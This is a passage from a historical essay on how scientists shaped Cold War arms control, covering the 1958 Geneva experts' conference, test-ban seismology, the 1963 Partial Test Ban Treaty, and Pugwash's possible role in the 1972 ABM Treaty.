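By then the Soviet Union had announced it was stopping its tests, and Dulles needed a way to respond. On 28 April Eisenhower wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposing that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. The State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Dulles had suggested such a meeting earlier that month, thinking Khrushchev would almost certainly refuse, but Khrushchev accepted on 9 May.

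PSAC's advice came early enough that it could have affected this letter, and Jacobson and Stein think the letter reflected both that advice and the growing pressure for a halt. But Dulles had raised the subject before PSAC studied it, and he cared mostly about world opinion. He had lacked a finding from inside the secret programme that a ban could be safe, and the scientists gave him one. Without that finding he might still have proposed a meeting of experts, but he would have had much more trouble persuading Eisenhower to suspend tests against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission.

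### Adler's arms control community

Emanuel Adler (1992) sees advisers like these as part of a larger American epistemic community. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he argues that this community developed the idea of nuclear arms control and that the idea then spread to the Soviet Union. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders based their expectations of one on theories and models that experts had built.

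The community had two main wings. One was made up of natural scientists, especially physicists who had worked on the bomb or on radar during the war. Many of them favoured disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. The other was made up of strategists, including economists, mathematicians and political scientists. They were first based at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Harvard and MIT became the community's other main bases.

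At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and, later, missiles. If one side's bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, its enemy has a reason to strike first, and in a crisis its own commanders have a reason to launch before they lose them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND and taught at Harvard, used game theory to show that enemies can share an interest in removing these reasons to attack. The aim became strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. Under this theory, Americans are safer if Soviet missiles are also safe from attack. Adler notes that most senior officers found the theory odd, because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

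Members learned secrets through military studies. More than twenty physicists from MIT joined Project Charles, which concluded in the early 1950s that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers. Experience on such projects became a useful qualification for later advisory work. The secret evidence sometimes changed an adviser's mind. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, directed the staff of the Gaither study of civil and military defence in 1957 and became convinced that no defence could protect the American people in a nuclear war. He then turned to arms control, joined PSAC and became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

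Adler identifies strategists who wanted military superiority as the arms controllers' main rivals. William Borden had argued as early as 1946 that a country could win a nuclear war by striking the enemy's forces. Supporters of complete disarmament were also rivals, although groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy sometimes helped the arms controllers.

Adler describes the expert community's influence as a kind of evolution in five stages. Experts first come up with a new idea, which competes with others. A government then selects it for political reasons. The idea lasts because its supporters hold office and organisations adopt it. It then spreads to other countries, and finally states change their behaviour. Adler's main case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, where American ideas became the basis for negotiations with Moscow.

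The second stage gives considerable support to the view that leaders choose the experts who suit them. Adler replies that a government can choose only among the ideas available to it, and that a theory of stability had to exist before Kennedy or Nixon could prefer it. The test ban fits his argument less well, because the community's members disagreed about the facts. RAND, where much of the theory of stability began, also produced the most damaging technical argument against a ban.

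### The Geneva network

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with equal numbers of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists. The Soviet and US governments disagreed about its purpose. Moscow thought a successful conference would commit everyone to a ban, and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, with its scientists. Washington maintained that the conference did not commit it to anything, and sent three junior State Department observers.

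Detecting explosions in the air and the sea caused little argument. Both produce sound waves, and explosions in the air also produce radio waves and radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, an aircraft collecting debris two to five days after a test could help establish closely when and where the test took place.

An explosion deep underground, like an earthquake, leaves only seismic waves. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record an initial upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record an initial downward movement. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion to test this, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

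The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air, and thought existing earthquake stations would cover other tests. American physicists Richard Latter of RAND and Harold Brown of Livermore calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

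Both sides recommended a version of Penney's plan. The next day Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations starting on 31 October and a one-year suspension of American tests. The Soviet Union tested a few more times in early November, and then none of the three powers tested again until September 1961. Scientific advice had never before helped bring about such a large restraint on nuclear weapons.

The experts left it to the politicians to decide which suspicious events would lead to an inspection, and that question outlasted everything the experts settled. The Western side wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

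A second Geneva conference in November and December, on preventing surprise attack, achieved nothing. Western experts wanted to discuss technical methods of observation, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss troop cuts and foreign bases. Adler quotes the Norwegian scholar Johan Holst, who observed that Western delegates often expected to convince the other side "by logical argument". In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian passed on PSAC's strong view, drawn from the two conferences, that the government needed better preparation and a deeper understanding of the technical problems. The United States had no permanent staff for this work.

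### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the suspension, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series. Only two of its eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, produced seismic records good enough for judging the Geneva network. These records suggested that an explosion of a given size made weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed. If so, a 5-kiloton explosion would resemble a smaller earthquake than expected, and because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, far more earthquakes each year would look like such an explosion.

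In January 1959 American diplomats told Tsarapkin that the threshold of the Geneva network was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. PSAC's leaders were open about this with senior officials. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows Killian presenting the new data to them himself. James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, called the new data considerably more reliable than the data from Rainier.

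Soviet scientists objected that fewer than thirty stations had been calibrated well enough to measure the two explosions. They also objected to using readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, a "shadow zone" where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. Including those readings made the explosions look smaller. Richards and Zavales consider these criticisms substantive, unlike the Soviet complaint that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismograph.

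Then Albert Latter of RAND worked out that an explosion could be hidden by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A buried bomb ordinarily crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back, and the seismic signal might fall by a factor of as much as 300. Killian appointed another panel, under Lloyd Berkner, which thought the method would make a bomb look about ten times smaller. The panel also suggested ways to improve detection, including using a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten and placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones.

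Bethe joined Latter in presenting the cavity theory to Soviet scientists at Geneva late in 1959. Bethe wrote that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", since the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They eventually accepted the theory, but not that it could work in practice. Chemical explosions in a salt mine in 1960 supported Latter's theory, though the muffling factor was below 300. Building a large cavity proved difficult. An American project to test the method with a nuclear charge of only 100 tons had spent more than $3.2 million by mid-1964 without starting to dig.

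### Teller's case and how it aged

Teller had argued since 1958 that the panels were ignoring deliberate evasion. He wrote that year that in the contest between "the bootlegger and the police", the bootlegger had a great advantage. Supporters of a ban had to show that a network would catch nearly all cheating, including by methods nobody had tried, whereas Teller only had to describe one method that might work. He also thought the weapons still to be developed were worth having, so he considered even a small risk of Soviet cheating enough reason not to give them up.

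Seismology could not settle that disagreement. An expert can estimate the chance of detecting a 5-kiloton explosion, but whether a 30% chance of being caught would deter the Soviet government depends on that government. Jacobson and Stein observe that scientists could give very different answers to such questions without violating their scientific integrity, depending on their political views and how the question was phrased. Bethe accepted the cavity theory, but in 1960 he still published a case for ending tests.

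Doubt about detecting nuclear tests spread through institutions that already disliked a ban. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy relied mainly on the Atomic Energy Commission for its information, and its frequent hearings kept the difficulties of detection in public view. In 1960 a study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that 21 detection posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, including large new airfields and hired icebreakers. Officials declared the study invalid within weeks.

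Later research strengthened the case for a ban. Romney had assumed that an explosion of Y kilotons produced a seismic magnitude of 3.9 + (2/3) log Y. By that formula, the magnitude 4.75 threshold that the United States proposed in February 1960 corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Measurements published in 1981 put it at about 10 kilotons for typical Nevada rock. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later tested, it was about 2.5 kilotons. In March 1960 Soviet negotiators had accepted the threshold, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests, but they would not accept a quota of inspections. Although none of the negotiators knew it, an agreement on those terms would have restricted Soviet testing more tightly than American testing.

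Seismologists also found a better way to identify explosions. The earlier method, checking the direction of the ground's first movement, often failed because background noise hid the start of the wave. In the early 1960s several researchers noticed that when an earthquake and an explosion send waves of the same size through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much larger waves along the surface. By the early 1970s it was clear that there were roughly zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that experts could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. Much of this progress came from research that the Berkner panel had recommended. Before 1960, the government had spent about $700,000 a year on the field.

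This does not make Teller's caution in 1959 unreasonable, since the evidence then came from only three explosions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a huge series that it had obviously been preparing for some time, and a panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the suspension. That December, the American Gnome test in New Mexico sent out stronger seismic waves than expected. But seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometres, though it was about 350 metres, and would have classified it as an earthquake if they had not known it was a test.

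### From a full ban to a partial one

The idea of banning only the tests that were easy to detect came from Senator Albert Gore, a congressional adviser to the American delegation, who proposed it in November 1958. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it because underground tests would continue.

Kennedy wanted an agreement more than Eisenhower had. In September 1961 he created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director joined the small committee of senior officials that settled American positions. The agency had its own scientists and a standing reason to look for agreements, so supporters of arms control now had full-time staff for the kind of preparation that the President's Science Advisory Committee had found missing. Jacobson and Stein think the agency helped, but give more weight to Kennedy, who studied the technical questions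 until he could judge the advice for himself.

New research allowed the United States to ask for fewer inspections. Better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In August 1962 American and British negotiators offered two treaties, one a full ban with fewer inspections than before and the other a partial ban with none. The Soviet Union rejected both.

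After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Moscow offered to accept two or three inspections a year and automatic seismic stations on its territory. American and Soviet scientists had proposed the stations at a Pugwash meeting. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections. On 31 January 1963, the day talks on these numbers ended, Teller warned Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced suspension of testing. Even if the two leaders had agreed on a number in between, the Senate might well have refused the treaty.

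On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban without a halt to underground tests. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, went to Moscow with instructions to try for a full ban first. The delegation's one seismologist, Frank Press, could not get a meeting with Soviet colleagues, who were supposedly all unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to the Western draft of 1962, and they initialled a nearly identical text on 25 July. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no verification provisions, because each side could watch for forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

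To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised extensive underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Teller told senators that by ratifying they would have "given away the future safety of this country". The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

The 1963 test ban greatly reduced fallout but did not noticeably slow weapons development, since the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

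### Cuba, fallout and state interest

Fear of fallout explains the terms of the treaty better than Adler's theory does. A ban designed only to reduce fallout would look much like this one. Radioactivity rose worldwide after the test series of 1961 and 1962, and several scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. But Jacobson and Stein found little public interest in the negotiations outside a few brief periods, such as the Soviet return to testing and the weeks around the treaty. Experts also contributed to the fear. Pauling and many physicians and biologists had done much to create it through petitions and the press, which did not require PSAC's access to the White House.

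The Cuban missile crisis helps to explain the timing of the partial test ban treaty, which Khrushchev refused two months before the crisis and accepted nine months after it. The crisis cannot explain the treaty's terms, because the text already existed. The crisis also did not lead to a full ban, although both leaders wanted one enough to keep bargaining over inspections.

Each government could also sign without giving up much militarily. Both had just finished their largest series of tests. American strategy was shifting towards attacks on Soviet weapons, so very large warheads, and the atmospheric tests they needed, mattered less. France and China, which still needed to test in the atmosphere, refused to join. National interests explain the earlier decisions less well. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, PSAC and Dulles disagreed about whether a halt to testing served American interests,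 and Eisenhower had to choose between them.

Evangelista argues that scientists working across the Cold War divide helped to shape Khrushchev's approach to the test ban. That would be an early case of Adler's fourth stage, the spread of ideas to a rival. But Khrushchev insisted in 1958 that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, and the Soviet government never accepted the American view that technical criteria should decide when to inspect. The treaty also did little for strategic stability, because it didn't make either side's missiles safer or limit how many they could build.

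By 1963 the arms controllers had nonetheless got through Adler's first two stages and part of the third. They had a theory, presidents who had adopted some of it, and an agency to keep it going. They probably made the most difference in 1958, when Eisenhower might easily have followed the Atomic Energy Commission and kept testing. They made much less difference in July 1963, when fallout and the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis favoured a partial ban, which also had few military drawbacks. The advisers may even have made a full ban harder to get. They had argued that suspending tests was safe because a monitoring network could detect violations, and this gave their opponents a standard that seismology could not yet meet. By the time it could, Washington and Moscow were both committed to testing underground.

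## Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1957 to 1972

The theory of strategic stability had little to do with the 1963 test ban, but it closely matches the terms of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In that treaty, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. American arms controllers had argued for years that missile defences were dangerous. The Soviet government also had to accept that idea, or at least the treaty's terms, and several scholars partly credit the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting since 1957. If these scholars are right, unofficial talks helped change a closed decision in a rival state.

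### How Pugwash worked

In London in July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. It warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in doubt, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Rotblat (2001), one of the signers, recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations under Stalin, and that preparations for a joint conference began soon after he died in 1953. Russell was a firm anti-communist, but he planned the meeting with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a Communist.

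The organisers had trouble raising money for a conference. Most of the wealthy people they wrote to refused or sent small sums, until Aristotle Onassis and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay for a conference in a place he chose. Eaton chose Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia where he had a lodge. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there, four of them from the Soviet Union. According to Kraft and colleagues, they aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with one another and educate the public.

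A small Continuing Committee ran Pugwash from then on. Its first members included Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. Joseph Rotblat was secretary general from 1959 to 1973. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that the committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and promised participants that nobody would quote them by name. The committee also set aside small rooms for private conversations and filled the evenings with concerts and picnics.

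The committee also stayed away from public protest. It was careful about using the word "peace" because Western governments associated the word with Soviet propaganda. In the early 1960s it came to regard Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. Pugwash had largely given up public pressure in the hope that governments would listen to it privately.

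Pugwash dropped Eaton for the same reason. He was friendly with Khrushchev, liked to speak at the conferences and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Money was short for years afterwards. The host country's science academy usually paid for each conference, but national groups had to cover their own travel. In 1963 the American group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, about $410,000 in 2019 money, but in most years it got by on about half of that (Karnofsky 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). The Ford Foundation began to give substantial help only in 1965.

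Attendance grew to 175 at the London conference of 1962. Western governments had distrusted Pugwash, but by then they were starting to find it useful. After a 1960 conference in Moscow they began to send their own people, and participants came to include Jerome Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and the British government scientist Solly Zuckerman. The State Department still had doubts, and in the early 1960s it forbade members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

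### The Soviet delegates and their government

The Soviet state sent people it considered politically reliable to Pugwash, and officials briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. They did not fit Rotblat's usual description of Pugwash scientists as "representing nobody but ourselves". In the early years, the state hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who, Evangelista suggests, could have reported directly to the top leadership.

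The delegates were also important at home. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat described the leader of the first Soviet delegation, Aleksandr Topchiev, as a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, an institution with some responsibility for military research. He was barely an outsider by the definition used for Western experts. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted in 1971 that Pugwash always qualified as a non-governmental organisation, and its meetings were often closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

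State control made the Soviet scientists harder to talk to. The historian Fabian Lüscher has studied how they dealt with that control before 1960. Soviet delegates had to keep the trust of both Moscow and their Western colleagues. A delegate who openly contradicted Moscow might lose the right to attend, while one who only repeated Moscow's position would convince Western colleagues that there was no point in talking.

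But the same control gave the Soviet scientists a route to their leaders that Rotblat and Rabinowitch, both political outsiders in their own countries, did not have. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised state few people can reach the leaders, but those who can have fewer rivals, and the leaders can act on their advice without persuading a legislature. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), he contrasts the privileged access of Soviet scientists with the position of American ones, who competed for attention with many other groups. A Soviet delegate with no ties to the state could have spoken more freely at Pugwash, but would have had no access to the leadership in Moscow afterwards.

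Emanuel Adler describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which experts in different countries made and maintained connections. This fits his account of how American arms control ideas reached the Soviet Union. Many of the arms controllers he writes about were at the American end. Around 1960, Wiesner, Kissinger and Thomas Schelling took part in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control.

The Pugwash conferences were too large and too infrequent for long technical arguments between the two superpowers. *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (Kubbig 1998) reports that participants at the 1960 Moscow meeting suggested a separate American-Soviet group to study arms control. The resulting Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group met confidentially, and Soviet officials attended at least one of its meetings, in December 1967. Much of the persuasion that scholars credit to Pugwash took place in this group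 and in other informal meetings, though the scientists might never have arranged these meetings if they had not first met at the conferences.

### Why a missile defence could reward a first strike

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile or warhead before it reaches its target. Arms controllers opposed it because of what happens in a crisis, even though such a weapon seems to threaten nobody.

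Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's before they could be launched. Without defences, a country that attacks must expect the remaining 100 warheads in reply. Those are enough to ruin its largest cities, so it has a strong reason not to attack. Now suppose each side builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads.

| Warheads that land on a country | No defences | Each side can stop 100 |
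|---|---|---|
| If it strikes first | 100 | 0 |
| If its enemy strikes first | up to 1,000 | up to 900 |

The defence is nearly useless against the full force, since 900 warheads still arrive, but it stops the entire reply. It therefore mainly protects the side that shoots first, so both sides have a reason to hurry, just as they do when their bombers are easy to destroy on the ground. A real defence would be less exact, but a real reply would also be easier to stop than a planned attack, because it would be poorly coordinated, coming from damaged forces with broken communications.

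The danger comes from a defence that is large compared with the force that would survive a first strike. If 900 of the 1,000 warheads would survive, for example because most of them were on submarines, a defence that stopped 100 would still leave 800 for a reply, and neither side would have a reason to rush to strike.

Arms controllers also thought that defences would speed up the arms race, because the easiest way to counter a defence is to build more warheads. In the example, a country that wants 100 warheads to get past a defence that can stop 100 needs 200 to survive a first strike. If a tenth of its force survives, it has to double that force from 1,000 to 2,000, or add 100 warheads that a first strike could not reach. The country that built the defence would then face up to 2,000 warheads but have enough interceptors to stop only 100, and would be worse off than if it had built nothing.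 The defender would probably lose such a race, because an interceptor with its radars is likely to cost more than the warhead it is meant to stop, and simple decoys are cheaper still.

The stability argument is not persuasive to a government that intends to strike first if war looks certain. Such a government would want a defence against whatever weapons it failed to destroy, and the Soviet military still planned this way in the early 1960s. A defence might also save lives if someone launched a few missiles by accident, or if a country with a small arsenal attacked. The stability argument appeals most to people who already believe that only the threat of retaliation reliably prevents war.

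The treaty followed this logic fairly closely. It barred each side from defending its whole territory and allowed only two defended areas, one around the capital and one around a launch site for intercontinental missiles. In 1974 the two sides reduced this to one area each. Under the theory, defending a launch site does little harm, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate without weakening the enemy's. The exception for capitals is harder to justify this way. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

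### From American scientists to Soviet ones

The American scientists developed this argument at home, in the advisory work and strategic studies that Adler describes, rather than at Pugwash. Pugwash meetings could produce new ideas, such as the automatic seismic stations that British Pugwash (2025) traces to a 1962 meeting. But on missile defence, the Americans arrived with a settled view and tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues.

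Evangelista writes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Soviet participants did not at first accept the idea of keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them that limits on missile defence would preserve each side's ability to retaliate.

The best evidence that the American scientists succeeded concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who headed the Soviet group. In January 1964 he seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. However, accounts of his views vary, and both witnesses belonged to the side that had been trying to persuade him.

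Soviet scientists later gave a similar account. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter that a group of them sent to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. In it, they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. The letter writers wanted American help against a new American missile defence programme, so they had reason to bring up the earlier episode. But their account was not especially flattering to Soviet science, which makes it more believable. They placed the persuasion in the late 1960s, several years after Millionshchikov's apparent change of mind, which suggests that it took more than a few conversations in 1964 to persuade the senior physicists.

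Not everyone had accepted the argument by 1967. At a Pugwash conference that year, one leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences, while a Soviet military official spoke against it. They would not have disagreed in front of foreigners if the delegates had all been presenting a single government position.

Rani Martin, who examined Evangelista's evidence in a 2022 case study of Pugwash and the treaty, thinks that most Soviet delegates needed the meetings to change their minds, even though they could read American journals. The articles in them were about whether missile defence was good for the United States, which gave a Soviet reader no reason to oppose it. At Pugwash, an American could explain why limits were in the Soviet interest, return to the argument if it failed the first time, and rely on a personal relationship to show that it was not a trick. Evangelista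 did find that some Soviet citizens who never attended had turned against missile defence through their own thinking and reading, but he considers them unusually independent.

### From Soviet scientists to the leadership

The Soviet decision belonged to a small group made up of party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Alexei Kosygin, and the members of an arms control commission. Evangelista argues that scientists who attended Pugwash could reach these people and did so at important moments. Some delegates knew members of the group personally. Others worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected, including the president of the Academy of Sciences, who argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. The leaders also learned of the 1967 disagreement among the Soviet delegates.

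This shows opportunity more than influence. There is very little direct evidence that scientists argued against missile defence to Brezhnev or Kosygin. They may have done so, since there is little evidence of any kind about the arms control advice Soviet leaders received.

The most useful document Evangelista found in the Moscow archives is a report on fifteen years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov wrote for the Academy of Sciences in September 1972, a few months after the treaty. It lists the ABM Treaty among the agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals, along with the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and others. Millionshchikov wrote that the meetings mattered because the experts who talked there could "unofficially inform those government bodies" responsible for the official talks. This contemporary Soviet account describes the same route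 that Evangelista proposes. But Millionshchikov was trying to justify further government support for Pugwash, and he claimed credit for nearly every major arms agreement of the period. The report is better evidence of how delegates were supposed to pass on ideas than of whether those ideas changed a decision.

Evangelista also notes that Soviet officials began to explain limits on missile defence in terms of strategic stability, in public and in private talks with Americans. They learned this argument during the years when Soviet scientists were making it. Kubbig goes further and concludes that the American scientists radically changed the Moscow leadership's position.

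There are two problems with this. Soviet officials could have used American language because it made negotiation easier, whether or not they believed it. They could also have heard the argument from American officials, who put it to them before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations that led to the treaty. Martin thinks those officials probably contributed to Soviet support for limits. If so, part of the change that Kubbig attributes to scientists came through ordinary diplomacy.

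Soviet strategy was also changing for other reasons. The historian David Holloway describes a shift during the 1960s from planning to strike just before an expected American attack to making sure that Soviet forces could retaliate after one. The new strategy made the case against missile defence much easier to accept. Pugwash scientists may have contributed to the shift by passing on American ideas about deterrence, but much of the pressure for it came from the Soviet military. Martin thinks scientists are far more likely to have tipped the balance on missile defence than to have caused this broader change.

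### Two readings of Soviet motives

Martin used the case to test six claims that supporters of Track II talks make about them.

| Claim | Evidence from Pugwash and the treaty |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | None |
| Participants change their policy preferences | Strong |
| They would not have changed them otherwise | Weak |
| Participants relay ideas to governments and so change policy | Weak |
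| Talks share information and build relationships | None for sharing information, strong for relationships |
| Talks promote solutions that both sides can accept and that improve policy | Weak |

The evidence is stronger for what happened among the scientists than for what happened inside the government. The relationships Martin found were between scientists, and they probably did not increase trust between officials.

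How much the scientists achieved depends largely on what Soviet leaders thought of missile defence. Martin considers two possibilities about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers all believed that an effective defence was impossible. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement with the United States and would have given up almost nothing by signing this one, so they would have signed it even if nobody had told them about strategic stability. In the second, which is Evangelista's view, a good deal of misplaced optimism about missile defence remained. The leaders would then have been giving up something they thought valuable, and wanting an agreement would not have been reason enough to sign, so the scientists' warnings would have been crucial.

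Taken literally, this implies about an even chance that the Soviet decision depended on the stability argument. The chance that it depended on Soviet scientists must be lower, because American officials were making the same argument. If the officials had an even chance of succeeding on their own, for instance, the chance that the decision depended on the scientists falls to about a quarter. Nobody knows how likely the officials were to succeed, but on Martin's assumptions the chance for the scientists seems unlikely to be much above a half.

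One reader of the case study noticed a tension in it. Martin calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II and writes of "very large effects", but also thinks it equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway, and says other considerations had already strongly disposed them to agree. The reader suggested replacing phrases such as "a good case" with probability ranges. The two positions are compatible if "very large" describes the size of the possible effect rather than how certain it is. A one-in-four chance of having decided whether two nuclear powers signed a major treaty is a lot for an organisation whose American branch was looking for $50,000 a year, even though the treaty would probably have happened without it.

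Another reader, who was writing a doctorate on the history of arms control, asked Martin whether the Pugwash talks were necessary for the treaty or merely helpful. The official negotiations were certainly necessary, and so was a private channel between Kissinger, by then the president's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador. Martin replied that Pugwash was not necessary. If it had any effect, it was to make the Soviet side want extensive limits and propose them. Without Pugwash, the bargaining might still have led Moscow to accept an American proposal, although Martin thought this quite unlikely. In that answer, he gave the scientists more credit than seems consistent with the two equally likely readings.

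The same reader worried that Martin had picked the case because it was a famous success, which would make it a poor guide to other talks. Martin answered that the aim was to find out how much good Track II can do at its best. If a few great successes account for most of the value of such work, as may be true of policy work generally, studying one is worthwhile. This is a fair defence, but anyone deciding whether to fund new talks also needs to know how many fail, and Martin accepted that one case cannot show this.

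Martin also concedes that limiting missile defences had only a small direct effect on the arms race. Neither country had near-term plans to defend itself against a full attack by the other, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Martin thinks the Soviet government was fairly pessimistic about missile defence by then, which seems to favour the first reading of its motives. If Soviet leaders still believed in missile defence, the scientists may have talked them out of something dangerous; otherwise, the scientists were helping to ban something that neither side was about to build.

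The treaty had political value in either case. It came with an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles, and together they improved relations and prepared the way for further talks. Martin thinks the offensive limits probably mattered more for the arms race and that Pugwash had little or no influence on them.

Whatever influence the scientists had seems to have come from two conditions. Soviet delegates had excellent connections in their own government, and they were recommending a policy that the leaders already had other reasons to like. Evangelista lists several of these reasons, including rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and fear of war among people who remembered the Second World War. The scientists would probably have failed if they had asked the same leaders to give up a weapon that worked.

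### What historians can establish

Historians who have worked in the archives tend to be more cautious than Kubbig about Pugwash's effect on policy. Pugwash took care not to leave much evidence. Kraft and Sachse found that its leaders preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone, partly because they feared espionage, and that the Continuing Committee's minutes often do little more than list agenda points. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review report*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. A historian would therefore expect to find few traces of influence even if Pugwash had a lot of it.

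Kraft and Sachse borrow a distinction between directly influencing a state's policy and influencing the climate of opinion in which officials make it. In earlier work with Holger Nehring, they judged that Pugwash had arguably influenced the climate of opinion and might have influenced policy directly. They have since suggested paying less attention to influence in the narrow sense and more to what Pugwash meant to its participants. They also treat Pugwash's long life as a sign that governments found it useful.

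That is reasonable for a history of Pugwash, but we can learn little about the treaty from it. Governments could have valued the conferences for reasons other than advice. Moscow wanted an audience for its foreign policy, and Washington and London wanted to know what people close to the Kremlin were thinking. Pugwash could have served both purposes for decades without changing any government's decisions.

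Testimony from politicians and negotiators has a similar weakness. Karnofsky, who was looking for examples of successful philanthropy, thought Rubinson's review made a fairly strong case for Pugwash, partly because it cites people closely involved in the test ban and ABM negotiations who credited the conferences directly. But an American negotiator, who knew what the Soviet delegates had said, was not in a good position to know why Brezhnev had agreed to the Soviet offer.

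Direct evidence from inside the Soviet leadership would be stronger. Evangelista had access to the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, which is more than most historians of Soviet security policy could hope for. But according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, he said while still writing his book that the archives held less than one might wish. He later singled out Millionshchikov's report as particularly valuable, but that report was a scientist's own account to his superiors of how useful the scientists had been.

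## Two outcomes under Nixon, 1969 to 1973: biological weapons and missile defence

Soviet leaders may have been ready to hear their scientists' arguments against missile defence. American scientists who made the same argument in 1969 were contradicting Richard Nixon, a new president who had just decided to build a missile defence system. They came within one vote of defeating him in the Senate. Less than four months later, Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely, as other scientists had been urging for years. Some of the same people were behind both campaigns, and the campaign against missile defence failed despite having better access.

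### The case against germ weapons

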